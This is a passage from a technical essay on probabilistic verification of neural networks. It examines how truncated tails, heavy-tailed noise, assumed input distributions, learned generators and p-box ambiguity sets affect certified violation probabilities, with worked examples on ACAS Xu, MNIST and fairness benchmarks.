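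This calculation assumes that σ is a third of the certified ε, the largest value the rule permits. The experiments appear to use this value, but the paper is ambiguous, because its description of them limits σ to a third of the *worst-case* ε, which is much smaller. The larger σ fits the published results for the two-layer convolutional arctan network, whose worst-case ε is 0.0375 and whose certified ε for independent normal noise is 0.2009. If σ is a third of the certified ε, the required margin is 1.24ε‖A‖₂. The results for bounded noise on the same network include margins slightly above and below this value, and interpolating between them predicts a certified ε of 0.2010. If σ were a third of the worst-case ε, the prediction would be about 0.234.

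The proof doesn't cover 88% of the images, but this doesn't mean that the networks fail on them. Two pixels slightly outside the range will rarely change the classification, and the true failure rate may well be close to 0.01%.

One remedy is to widen the box. If the excluded probability mass is to be at most one in a million, each of the 784 pixels may leave its interval with a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, so the box must extend to 6.1 standard deviations. This doubles its width for the same noise, and the line above each relu is then at least about twice as far from the relu in the middle of the interval. For the arctan network, interpolating as before gives a largest certifiable σ of roughly 0.036, down by nearly half from the 0.067 implied by the published result. This is still about six times what the worst-case analysis achieves with a box of 6.1 standard deviations, so the probabilistic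 analysis keeps most of its advantage.

The other remedy is to assume that the noise in each pixel is truncated or clipped at three standard deviations. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality in the previous section then works with a better constant. Symmetric noise that stays closer to zero has a smaller E[exp(sW)], so each factor is at most exp(s²Ai²σ²/2), its value for the full normal distribution. The required margin becomes 4.29σ‖A‖₂ instead of 3.72σ‖A‖₂, and the certified ε for the arctan network drops only from 0.201 to about 0.195. The published certificate is nearly right for this kind of noise, but real cameras clip at black and white, not at three standard deviations from each pixel's true value.

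### The missing 1.3% in ACAS Xu

With only five inputs, a limit of three standard deviations excludes far less probability, but it can still largely determine the result. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a verification tool that uses ProbStars. A ProbStar is a region described by linear inequalities, together with a normal distribution over its variables. The tool carries the input region through the network, splits it wherever a ReLU's input changes sign, and adds up the probabilities of the pieces that lead to an unsafe output.

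In the ACAS Xu tests, the permitted ranges end three standard deviations from the mean, so the box formed by the five input ranges has probability 0.9973^5 = 0.9866, and the remaining 1.34% is excluded. Tran and colleagues call the distribution a truncated Gaussian, but they do not rescale it so that its total probability is 1. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines the probability of a ProbStar as the probability of its region under the normal distribution. The tool therefore reports a probability of 0.9866 rather than 1 for Property 3 on network 1-7, where every piece is unsafe.

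Property 2 counts an output as unsafe if "clear of conflict" receives the highest of the five scores. For network 1-6, the tool reports the following:

| Column | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I-Prob | Probability of the box, P(X ∈ B) | 0.9866 |
| US-Prob-LB and US-Prob-UB | Bounds on the probability that X is in the box and unsafe | 0.00000907 for both |
| US-Prob-Min | Lower bound on P(X ∈ U) for unbounded inputs | 0.00000907 |
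| US-Prob-Max | Upper bound on P(X ∈ U) for unbounded inputs, equal to US-Prob-UB + 1 − I-Prob | 0.0134 |

US-Prob-LB and US-Prob-UB leave out the probability mass in the cut-off tails. US-Prob-Max correctly adds all of it to the upper bound, which makes that bound almost 1,500 times as large. A reader who quotes only US-Prob-LB and US-Prob-UB will miss this correction.

Goubault and Putot list the results that ProbStar's developers published in 2023. The correction to these results is proportionally largest for the networks that look safest. For Property 2, the published figure for network 5-3 was 0.0000000018, and the excluded mass is about seven million times as large. For network 1-6 the figure was 0.0000187, and the excluded mass is more than 700 times as large. For network 2-2 it was 0.035, to which the excluded mass adds only a little over a third.

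Which figure a user needs depends on the purpose of the box. The input ranges are part of Property 2, so an encounter outside them cannot violate the property, and the smaller figure is appropriate. Dividing that figure by 0.9866 gives the failure rate for encounters within the ranges, which is only slightly higher. If the ranges are only there to make the computation possible, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.00000907 to 0.0134. Wider ranges would not narrow this interval, because the benchmark derives the standard deviations from the ranges, so the excluded mass stays at 1.34%.

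The smaller figure is uncertain. The tool splits the input region exactly but estimates the normal probabilities numerically, and for network 1-6 it adds the estimates for 80,621 unsafe pieces. Goubault and Putot reran the 2023 analysis and obtained 0.0000156 on eight processor cores, 0.0000068 on four and 0.0000072 on one. The largest of the published and rerun results is 2.8 times the smallest, although the developers describe the method as exact.

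Plain sampling gave a much lower estimate, which is more worrying. Tran and colleagues also drew ten million random inputs and estimated the probability at 0.0000004, which corresponds to four unsafe samples. If the true value were 0.00000907, they should have found about 91. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap, so either the sampler used a different distribution or the summed estimates are about 20 times too high.

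Goubault and Putot's own method gives a sound upper bound of 0.020 for the same network and property. This bound is about a thousand times the ProbStar figure and not very informative, but it does not rely on estimated probabilities. Adding the excluded probability mass raises it to 0.033 for unbounded inputs. Goubault and Putot list unbounded distributions as future work for this method and expect the extension to require mainly implementation work. Their simpler method, which keeps a separate distribution for each neuron, can already handle unbounded distributions.

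*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) excludes unbounded inputs from the start by requiring the input density to be zero outside a bounded box. The method encloses the cumulative distribution function of the output between two curves that converge to it. In one example, a small network classifies irises from two features that follow beta distributions, which lie between 0 and 1, so there are no tails to cut. The paper also includes experiments with Gaussian inputs. A user who applies the method to unbounded noise has to add the excluded probability mass to the upper curve. If the user cuts the density without rescaling it, the lower curve needs no correction and levels off below 1, which the method permits.

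### Ellipsoids instead of boxes

In an older paper, *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) first choose a region that contains the input with probability at least p, then try to prove that the network is safe everywhere in it. If they succeed, the violation probability is at most 1 − p. Everything outside the region counts as unsafe, so the bound is sound for unbounded inputs without further correction.

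The region is an ellipsoid around the mean m, with a shape that follows the covariance matrix Σ:

(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) ≤ r².

The left side is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. For normal inputs it follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so r² is the p-quantile of that distribution. If the user knows only the mean and covariance, the expected squared distance is still n. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds r² with probability at most n/r², and setting this bound to 1 − p gives r² = n/(1 − p). With two inputs and p = 0.95, r² is 5.99 for a normal distribution and 40 for an unknown one, so the ellipse for the unknown distribution has 6.7 times the area.

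To prove that the whole ellipsoid is safe, Fazlyab and colleagues replace each activation y = relu(z) with constraints that hold for every z, such as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = zy. They then solve a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can handle. They tested the method only on small random networks with two normally distributed inputs and a single hidden layer of up to 50 neurons. They computed a region that must contain at least 95% of the outputs and compared it with 10,000 samples.

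The method's weakness is that it counts every input outside the ellipsoid as unsafe. In the running example, the variances are 4/3 for x1 and 1/4 for the signal. When distances are scaled by these variances, the unsafe point closest to the centre is (1, 1), at a squared distance of 3/4 + 4 = 4.75. Even with a perfect analysis of the network, the best bound this method can give from the mean and covariance alone is 2/4.75 = 42%, while the true probability is 0.67%.

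When there are many inputs, the shape of the region also matters. With 784 independent normal features and an excluded mass of one in a million, the ellipsoid is a ball with a radius of 31.4 standard deviations, while the box extends only 6.1 along each axis. If L has 784 equal coefficients c, it can fall by 4,760cσ within the box but only by 880cσ within the ball, because the corners of the box are far from its center. If L depends on a single feature, it can fall about five times as far within the ball as within the box. If only the mean and covariance are known, the radius for the same excluded mass is 28,000 standard deviations, which is too large to be useful.

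### When the tail is heavier than assumed

So far the excluded mass was reliable because it came from a known normal distribution. In practice, data describe the tails of a distribution worst. The table compares the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution that has three degrees of freedom and the same variance. The Student-t distribution is also a symmetric bell curve, but its tails fall off much more slowly.

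| Distance above the mean | Normal | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.69% |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.0000001% | 0.095% |

At two standard deviations, the Student-t tail is smaller than the Gaussian tail, and an engineer would need thousands of readings to tell the two apart there. At six standard deviations, the Student-t tail is almost a million times larger.

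The error from underestimating the tails therefore depends on where the unsafe region lies. In the running example, the region begins at two standard deviations, and replacing the normal signal with a Student-t signal of the same variance raises the violation probability only from 0.67% to 0.78%. If the region began at six standard deviations, the normal model's estimate would be practically useless.

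The excluded mass is even more sensitive to the assumed distribution when there are many features. With 784 independent features, the box of 6.1 standard deviations excludes one input in a million if the features are normal, but 76% of inputs if they are Student-t. To exclude only one in a million Student-t inputs, the box would have to extend to about 690 standard deviations, and linear bounds over such a region would be useless.

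An ellipsoid based only on the mean and covariance remains valid for Student-t noise, because its guarantee covers every distribution with that mean and covariance. The guarantee requires a finite variance, which the Cauchy distribution in the *SAVER* demonstration lacks. A user with such inputs would have to choose the region from estimated quantiles instead. For a small excluded mass, these quantiles lie far out in the tail, where observations are scarce.

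## Whether the assumed distribution is the right one

An assumed normal distribution can have the right tail shape but the wrong standard deviation. Suppose the unsafe region lies beyond a flat boundary, and the verifier computes a violation probability of one in a million for normal inputs. The boundary is then 4.75 assumed standard deviations from the mean. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger, the boundary is only 3.96 true standard deviations away, and the violation probability is 37 in a million.

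| True standard deviation, relative to the assumed one | Actual rate where the verifier reports one in a million |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3 in a million |
| 1.1 | 8 in a million |
| 1.2 | 37 in a million |
| 1.5 | 765 in a million |

The relative error grows as the event gets rarer. The same 20% change multiplies a probability of one in a hundred by 2.6 and a probability of one in a billion by almost 300.

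Whether the standard deviation is right depends on what the distribution is supposed to describe. This varies a lot between papers, and often within a single paper.

| Method | Task | Assumed input distribution | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues | Fairness of small income classifiers | Independent features, or one of two Bayesian networks | An older benchmark based on census data |
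| Boetius and colleagues | ACAS Xu | Uniform over a box | The ranges in the property |
| Boetius and colleagues | Fairness, up to eight features | Bayesian network | Fitted to 102,621 census records |
| Wang and Tsiotras | Digits and small photographs | Normal noise around one image | Chosen radius of 0.02 or 0.01 |
| Wang and Tsiotras | Verification competition benchmarks | Normal noise around one input | Scaled to the competition's input ranges |
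| Kofnov and colleagues | Irises, introductory example | Beta distributions | Assumed |
| Kofnov and colleagues | Diabetes patients | Normal noise on one feature | Spread of that feature between patients |
| Kofnov and colleagues | Irises and wines with missing values | Gaussian mixtures | Computed from 50 imputed observations |
| Li and colleagues | ACAS Xu, rocket landing | Normal | Popularity of normal noise models |

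Most of these choices serve to compare verifiers, and they are reasonable for that purpose. Wang and Tsiotras doubled the noise range for one set of image classifiers because the original was too small to be a meaningful challenge. That is a good reason to change a benchmark, but the change wasn't based on how much noise cameras produce.

### Noise around one input

A certificate for noise around a single image applies to repeated measurements of the same scene, so the assumed distribution is right if the errors in those measurements follow it. This is the easiest kind of input distribution to test, because a fixed camera can photograph the same scene a few thousand times.

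The scale of the noise is worth checking before its shape. For the handwritten digits, Wang and Tsiotras choose the standard deviation so that 99.7% of the noise vectors lie within a ball of radius 0.02. In 784 dimensions, that radius is 30 standard deviations, so the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of only 0.00067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file are 0.0039 apart, or almost six standard deviations. Rounding to the nearest grey level would remove the noise from all but two or three of the 784 pixels. The certificates may well be correct for the stated noise, but that noise is too fine for an ordinary image file to store.

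The competition benchmarks have the same feature. The surface of their 99.7% ellipsoid meets each axis at the end of the original range. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, this puts the end of each range 4.2 standard deviations from the centre, whereas Goubault and Putot put it at three. Two papers can therefore both report results for "ACAS Xu with Gaussian inputs" while using distributions whose widths differ by 40%, twice the error in the opening example.

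The shape of the noise also matters, even when its range is fixed. In the random attacks by Weng and colleagues, full-ε noise succeeded on 72% of the images and uniform noise on 25%. These percentages count images on which at least one attempt succeeded, so they are not violation probabilities. Full-ε noise succeeded more often because its variance is ε², compared with ε²/3 for uniform noise, which makes the standard deviation of a weighted sum of the pixels √3 times as large.

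A factor of √3 in the noise's standard deviation can change the failure probability by a factor of about a billion. Suppose full-ε noise fools the network on an image about once in 300,000 attempts. If the safety margin is roughly linear and many pixels contribute to it, the margin is nearly normal and the boundary is 4.5 standard deviations away. Under uniform noise the boundary is 7.8 standard deviations away, and the failure probability drops to about 3 in 10¹⁵, too low for any feasible number of uniform samples to find a failure. A user who knows only that the noise stays within ±ε cannot tell which of these two probabilities applies.

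Kofnov and colleagues add normal noise to one randomly selected feature of each diabetes patient, with a standard deviation equal to that feature's standard deviation across the test set. If the noise represented measurement error, the instrument's errors would be as large as the differences between patients. The noise makes more sense as a model of a patient whose value for that feature is almost unknown. The calculation is the same under both interpretations, but checking the distribution requires different data for each.

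When the assumed distribution is noise around reference inputs, it also depends on which inputs are chosen. Boetius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Converse and colleagues (2020) on one ACAS Xu network. They drew 25 reference inputs at random, five for each steering advisory, because the training data are not public. They let the first two features vary by up to 5% of their range and bounded the probability of each advisory to within 0.1 percentage points. Even around the 20 reference inputs for which the advisory is a turn, the network output "clear of conflict" for between 62% and 97% of the perturbed inputs. This suggested that the network tends to output "clear of conflict" in general, contrary to what Converse and colleagues had concluded. Boetius and colleagues give little weight to either conclusion, because 25 points are a tiny sample of the input space.

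A bound can be tight to a tenth of a percentage point around each reference input and still leave the behaviour of the network as a whole undetermined. Determining that behaviour also requires a distribution over the reference inputs.

### Uniform over a box

Even for someone who knows only the permitted ranges, a uniform distribution is a substantive assumption, because it depends on whether an input is expressed as, for example, a distance or the logarithm of that distance. Suppose another aircraft is between 1 and 100 km away, and a network gives bad advice whenever the distance is below 2 km. The probability of bad advice is about 1% if the distance is uniformly distributed, but about 15% if its logarithm is.

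| What is uniform | Probability of a distance below 2 km |
|---|---|
| Position on the map | 0.03% |
| Distance | 1.0% |
| Logarithm of the distance | 15% |
| One divided by the distance | 51% |

All four descriptions use the same range and no other information, yet the largest resulting probability is about 1,700 times the smallest. All four are plausible. Engineers often use logarithms for quantities that span several orders of magnitude, and a stereo camera measures a displacement between two images that is inversely proportional to the distance. If a network's designer switches its input from distance to log distance and the verifier still assumes a uniform input, the violation probability changes by a factor of 15, although the system behaves exactly as before.

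Physical reasoning can sometimes identify the right row. If traffic is spread evenly over the map, the first row is right. Symmetry is a less reliable guide than it may seem. An aircraft in forward flight meets more traffic ahead of it than behind, so the bearing of the other aircraft is not uniform, even if no direction seems special.

The uniform distribution needs no such justification when it is used to measure volume. Under it, the violation probability is the fraction of the box's volume that is unsafe, which is a fact about the network, the box and the chosen coordinates. For Property 2 on ACAS Xu network 4-3, Boetius and colleagues bound this fraction between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour of computation, and a slower exact method gives 1.43%. Such fractions are a good way to compare two networks with the same inputs, and the comparison makes no claim about encounters unless someone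 interprets the fractions as frequencies.

The unsafe fraction of the input volume can be larger or smaller than the frequency of unsafe inputs. For network 2-2, one minute of computation proves that at most 2.62% of the volume is unsafe, while the published ProbStar estimate for normally distributed inputs over the same ranges was 3.5%. Normally distributed inputs concentrate near the middle of each range, so the estimate may be higher because the unsafe region is more central than average. The estimate may also be wrong, given the discrepancies in ProbStar's estimates for network 1-6.

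### A model of a population

In the fairness tests, the input distribution describes people, and the right one is that of the population the network will make decisions about. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues published a benchmark for such tests with their verifier FairSquare in 2017. The benchmark's small networks use age, years of education and, in one case, capital gains to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A network passes if the rate of positive decisions for the disadvantaged group is at least 0.85 times the rate for the advantaged group.

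The benchmark has three populations. In the first, all features are independent. The second is a Bayesian network that links the features but keeps similar marginals. The third adds the rule that years of education cannot exceed age, and enforces it by clipping larger values to the person's age. This creates an unrealistic group of people whose years of education equal their age.

Boetius and colleagues reran the benchmark and noticed that all three populations include people with negative ages. They therefore repeated the tests with realistic ranges, using truncated normal distributions. (They call these distributions clipped, but they are truncated in the sense used here.) The verdicts for the network with three inputs were as follows:

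| Population | Original ranges | Realistic ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Fair | Fair |
| Bayesian network | Fair | Unfair |
| Bayesian network with the education rule | Fair | Unfair |

The verdict on the same network changes only when a Bayesian network replaces the assumption of independent features and the negative ages are also removed. An analyst who started from the original independent population and varied one assumption at a time would have found the verdict stable and stopped testing.

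A second fairness test, which compares only qualified people, gave nearly the same pattern. The neural network passed in all three original populations. With realistic ranges, it passed under independence and failed under the plain Bayesian network. Under the Bayesian network with the education rule, the test was still undecided after 15 minutes, whereas the original version had taken 56 seconds. The authors suspect that the neural network's decision boundary is intricate in a region that gains probability once the impossible people are removed.

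A verdict shows only which side of 0.85 the ratio falls on, so some of these changes could come from small shifts in the ratio. The other two networks in the benchmark passed every test with realistic ranges. Still, a regulator who relied on the original results would have approved a network that fails in the more realistic population.

Boetius and colleagues built their own census benchmark using a distribution fitted to data, and they judge the fit reasonably good for the marginals and the correlations. The fitted distribution still depends on many modelling choices. To keep the probability tables small, they made marital status depend on age only through three age groups, so a 17-year-old is as likely to be married as a 34-year-old with the same values for the other features that determine marital status. The records cover only people over 16 who work at least one hour a week and earn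 at least $100 a year, so the result does not apply to a bank's unemployed applicants.

The largest version has 2.4 billion possible combinations of feature values, so the 102,621 records cover at most one combination in 23,000. The structure of the Bayesian network supplies the probabilities of the rest. This is the intended use of such models, but it means the verifier adds up probabilities that are mostly inferred rather than observed.

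The authors themselves warn that, in real fairness checks, the distribution should not come from the dataset that trained the network. They say domain experts should construct it carefully, and an auditor might even design it adversarially to find a plausible population in which the network fails. The adversarial approach seems especially useful because it lets the auditor search over input distributions instead of relying on a single assumed one.

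### Learned generators

No expert can write down a distribution over photographs. Mangal and colleagues therefore start from the premise that a generative model of the inputs can be built. A generator is a function G, usually another neural network, that turns a short list of random numbers Z into an artificial input G(Z). If Z consists of independent standard normal variables, a verifier can treat G and the network f as one long network and compute

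P(G(Z) ∈ U) = P(Z ∈ G⁻¹(U)),

where G⁻¹(U) is the set of all random numbers that G turns into an unsafe input.

This is very attractive mathematically, because the user draws the features of Z independently from a distribution that is known exactly. All the difficulty then lies in whether G(Z) resembles the inputs that the network will receive.

This calculation assigns probability zero to inputs that the generator cannot produce, and there are usually many. If Z has 100 numbers and an image has 784 pixels, the possible outputs of G form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, which has no volume. Real images with independent noise in every pixel lie off this surface with probability one, however close they are to it.

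The two-input network shows why being close is not enough. Suppose that x1 is uniform on [−2, 2], and that the generator has learned that x2 is half of x1. It produces only points on the line x2 = x1/2. This line touches the unsafe region, where x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 2, at the single point (2, 1), so the violation probability is exactly zero. In reality, let x2 be half of x1 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, with nothing to limit the value that reaches the network. The average distance from the line is tiny compared with the range of the inputs. Yet whenever x1 is close to 2, a small positive error pushes the input into the unsafe region, and the true violation probability is

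½ × 0.05 × 0.399 ≈ 1.0%.

The factor 0.399 comes from averaging the tail probability over x1, and it is the height of the standard normal curve at zero. A user can repair this generator by adding the noise to its output as another random variable. The result then depends on the distribution chosen for that noise.

A training set can also miss rare conditions entirely. If a condition occurs in one of every million images, a training set of 100,000 independent images has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The generator may still produce the condition by recombining features of its training images, but nothing in its training makes it do so at the right rate.

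The Gaussian mixtures in the table are a modest version of the same idea. Following an earlier paper, Kofnov and colleagues delete a quarter or half of the test data, use a standard statistical program to impute 50 new observations, and use mixtures computed from these as the input distribution. They then compare their bounds with 100 million random samples. If the samples come from the same mixtures, agreement confirms that the bounds were calculated correctly, but not that the mixtures are the right input distribution. Comparing the mixtures with the deleted values would test that directly.

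### What ten thousand recordings can support

Suppose an engineer fits a model to 10,000 recorded inputs, drawn independently from the distribution the network will receive in use. Using this model, the verifier certifies that the probability of a violation is at most one in a million. How far do the recordings support this bound?

1. The recordings determine the distribution of any single number computed from the input, such as the safety margin, only to a limited accuracy. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − β, the observed cumulative distribution function is nowhere further from the true one than √(ln(2/β)/(2N)). For N = 10,000 and β = 0.05, this is 0.014.
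2. In the tail, a direct count does better. If a region has probability p, the chance that none of N recordings falls in it is (1 − p)^N. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. If none of the 10,000 recordings lies in the set that the verifier could not prove safe, the engineer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is at most 0.03%, or 300 in a million.
3. The proof that all other inputs are safe contributes nothing to the question of how often inputs fall in the remaining set.
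4. The recordings and the proof together thus support a figure of 300 in a million. The rest of the way down to one in a million comes from the shape of the fitted model in a region where there are no recordings.

The first step uses the sample-size formula from the beginning, solved for the error and extended to cover every threshold at once. Reaching an accuracy of one in a million with this formula would take 1.8 trillion recordings. With the count in the second step, it takes only about three million, provided there are no failures. Running the network on each of those recordings could achieve the same accuracy without a verifier or an assumed distribution. For the ProbStar figure of 0.0000000018 on network 5-3, the same rule requires 1.7 billion encounters.

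The fourth step is the most open to objection, because a fitted model uses all 10,000 recordings, and even the ordinary ones carry information about the tail if the shape of the distribution is known. With 10,000 readings of a normal variable, the estimated standard deviation is within about 1.4% of the true value with 95% confidence. If the mean is known, an estimated rate of one in a million then corresponds to a true rate between 0.7 and 1.4 in a million. Assuming a normal shape has therefore narrowed the uncertainty from a factor of 300 to a factor of 1.4 without any additional recordings. This improvement depends on the assumption being right, and the recordings cannot show that it is right at 4.75 standard deviations, because they almost certainly include no value that far out.

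The same calculation applies to the imputed values. Fifty independent values determine a cumulative distribution function only to within 0.19. For irises with one uncertain feature and a quarter of the data deleted, Kofnov and colleagues compute upper and lower curves for the output that are on average 0.01 apart. If the 50 values were all that anyone knew about the missing feature, the network analysis would be about twenty times as precise as the evidence for its input.

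Engineers can also estimate the probability of a rare event from more common ones by assuming independence. Suppose that an input is unsafe only if two features are both extreme, each with a probability of one in a thousand. In 10,000 recordings, each extreme occurs about ten times, so the engineer can estimate both probabilities roughly and multiply them to get one in a million. Now suppose that the features are dependent and both are extreme in 100 of every million inputs. There is still a 37% chance that none of the recordings contains both extremes, so the recordings can easily fail to reveal that the estimate is 100 times too low.

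Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They showed that testing to the failure rates expected of life-critical systems would take far too long. They also examined the standard alternative, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions' failure probabilities are multiplied. This assumes that the versions fail independently, which they argued no feasible experiment can establish at such low rates. Probabilistic verification of neural networks has the same problem with its assumption about how often different inputs occur.

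### When physics supplies the tail

The best reply to the argument above is that engineers also base their distributions on knowledge of how errors arise, not just on recordings. When a converter rounds a voltage to the nearest step, the rounding error cannot exceed half a step as long as the voltage is within range, and no trials are needed to establish this. Physicists also understand well why thermal noise in a resistor is normally distributed. In such cases, evidence from outside the sample supports the shape of the tail, so a certified rate far below 3/N can be reasonable.

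How widely this reply applies depends on why the distribution's shape was assumed. A common argument is that noise is the sum of many small independent effects, so the central limit theorem makes it normal. But the theorem is weakest in the tail, where it is needed here. For a sum of one million independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the standard error bound (the Berry-Esseen theorem) guarantees only that the cumulative distribution function is within about 0.0005 of the normal one, which is 500 times the rate in question. Sharper theorems do control the tail, but they require the individual effects to have light tails themselves.

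Physical models also tend to describe a working instrument. Suppose a sensor's noise is normally distributed, but in one of every 10,000 readings a loose connection makes the standard deviation five times as large. The probability that the noise exceeds 4.75 times the working sensor's standard deviation rises from one in a million to 18 in a million. Almost all of the risk then comes from the fault, which a model of the working sensor leaves out. An engineer would expect to see the fault once in 10,000 recordings, and might well discard that reading as an outlier.

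Physics can justify an assumed distribution for noise, meaning the spread of repeated measurements around one true value. It is much less useful for population frequencies, such as how often a pedestrian steps into the road at night or how many loan applicants have two jobs, and for such inputs the limit of 3/N is hard to avoid.

A verifier can at least show how sensitive its result is to the assumed distribution. The user can fix the acceptable probability of failure and ask how large the standard deviation may be, instead of fixing the standard deviation and computing the probability. In the opening example, a user who can tolerate ten failures in a million can accept a standard deviation up to 11% above the assumed one. An engineer who knows the sensor can judge whether 11% is a comfortable margin far more easily than whether one in a million is the right failure rate. If several parameters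 are uncertain, or the shape of the distribution is, a single margin is not enough. The verifier then needs a set of distributions as input, such as a p-box, which sets lower and upper limits on a cumulative distribution function.

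## Bounds over a set of distributions

A verifier can compute a bound for many candidate distributions at once, so that the user does not have to pick one. The *ambiguity set* contains every distribution that the user considers possible. The *upper probability* of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives to it, and the *lower probability* is the smallest. If δ is a sound bound on the upper probability of the unsafe region U, the guarantee becomes:

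If the true distribution belongs to the ambiguity set, then P(X ∈ U) ≤ δ.

A bound over a set of distributions is still conditional, but the condition is easier to satisfy. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) treats verification generally as proving that a property of the output distribution holds for every input distribution in a given set. One test was whether networks are less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, whatever the distribution of the small amount of noise added to the images. The paper's verifier raised the proven success rate in these comparisons from 5% to 23%, which is still a weak guarantee because random guessing would get 50%.

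An ambiguity set separates random variation from uncertainty about a fixed quantity. Suppose the clipping instrument in the two-input example has a fixed calibration error of unknown size, at most 0.1 in either direction. The signal is then normal with standard deviation 0.5 and a mean m between −0.1 and 0.1. The signal varies randomly between readings, but the calibration error stays the same. The violation probability is 0.35% if m is −0.1 and 0.90% if m is 0.1. Treating m as random and uniform gives an average of 0.59%. That average is useful to a manufacturer with thousands of instruments whose errors are uniformly distributed, but a user with a single instrument might have one whose violation probability is 0.90% for as long as it is in service.

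### From a p-box to weighted intervals

A p-box is an ambiguity set for a single feature, bounded by a lower and an upper cumulative distribution curve. For the miscalibrated instrument, the upper curve has m = −0.1 and the lower curve has m = 0.1, because a lower mean makes small readings more likely.

Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, replace the two curves with staircases, which turns the p-box into a list of weighted intervals. With four steps, the calculation for the instrument runs as follows:

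1. Divide the probability scale into four steps of 1/4.
2. For each step, find the reading at which the upper curve reaches the start of the step and the reading at which the lower curve reaches its end. These are the ends of an interval with weight 1/4. The four intervals are [−1, −0.24], [−0.44, 0.10], [−0.10, 0.44] and [0.24, 1].
3. Divide the range of x1 into quarters and pair each with each interval for x2. If the inputs are independent, this gives 16 boxes with weight 1/16 each.
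4. Enclose the network's outputs for each box.
5. Add the weights of all boxes whose outputs could be unsafe. The sum is an upper bound on the upper probability. The total weight of the boxes whose outputs are certainly unsafe is a lower bound on the lower probability.

The list of weighted intervals is an *interval Dempster-Shafer structure*. It fixes the probability assigned to each interval but not how that probability is distributed within it. The intervals for x2 overlap because the mean is uncertain.

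Two of the 16 boxes touch the unsafe region, one of them only at a corner, and none lies inside it. The violation probability is therefore between 0 and 12.5%. Finer steps bring the bounds close to the exact range:

| Intervals per input | Boxes | Bounds on P(X ∈ U) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0 to 12.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.25% to 1.04% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.33% to 0.90% |
| Exact range | | 0.35% to 0.90% |

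These figures also depend on how the verifier encloses the outputs in step 4. On the box where x1 is between 1 and 2 and x2 is between 0.24 and 1, h1 = x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 1.76, and h2 = x1 + x2 lies between 1.24 and 3. Plain interval arithmetic subtracts these ranges as if h1 and h2 were unrelated, which gives a range of −3 to 0.52 for y1 = h1 − h2. But x1 cancels, so y1 = −2·x2, which is between −2 and −0.48.

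Goubault and Putot's 2024 zonotopic method finds the tighter range. A *zonotope*, the image of a cube under a linear map, represents how each neuron depends on the original inputs, so shared terms cancel. The method sends one zonotope through the network for each box and adds a new independent error term wherever a ReLU's input can be positive or negative.

The marginals no longer have to be single distributions, but step 3 still multiplies weights, so the inputs must be independent. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For Property 2 on ACAS Xu, Goubault and colleagues divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 boxes. Analyzing network 1-6 took 46 seconds. Because they had chosen these divisions by hand, they also tried a procedure that starts with one interval per input and refines automatically. It took 112 seconds and gave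 an upper bound of 2.8%, compared with 2.0% for the manual choice. The marginals in these tests were precise normal distributions, so the width of the bounds comes entirely from the analysis rather than from uncertainty about the input distribution.

A p-box also contains many distributions that the user may not have had in mind. For the instrument, it includes every distribution between the two curves, normal or not. The non-normal distributions don't change the limit on the probability of a signal above 1, because the normal distribution with m = 0.1 already attains it. They do matter when the unsafe region is in the middle of the range. The normal distributions in the set give a signal between −0.1 and 0.1 a probability of at most 16%, but some non-normal ones give it 31%.

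### Sampling from a p-box

A wide interval can come from a large ambiguity set or from a loose analysis of the network. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) offers a way to tell how much each contributes. Its method covers the input p-boxes with samples and runs the network on those samples, which avoids the enclosures that make the set-based method conservative.

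A set-based bound is sound however coarse the intervals are, though coarser intervals make it wider. A result based on a finite sample needs an error bound, because the sample guarantees nothing about the inputs between its points. This error bound depends on how densely the samples cover the p-boxes. Chwiałkowski and colleagues prove such error bounds and show how to build the coverings for arbitrary p-boxes.

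In the two-input network, moving x2 by 0.01 moves the output by 0.02 wherever y1 = −2·x2. If every possible value of x2 is within 0.01 of a sample, a sampled output of −1.99 does not rule out an unsafe input nearby. The error bound has to allow for this, so the verifier would have to count every output up to −1.98 as possibly unsafe.

Even without an error bound, single members of the p-box can help show how loose a set-based result is. The violation probability under any one member is a lower limit on the upper probability, and the set-based result is an upper limit. For the instrument, setting m = 0.1 gives a violation probability of 0.90%. If a set-based tool returns 1.04%, at most 0.14 percentage points can be due to loose analysis. Chwiałkowski and colleagues use their method on ACAS Xu both as a standalone verifier and as a partial check of this kind.

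### Leaving the dependence open

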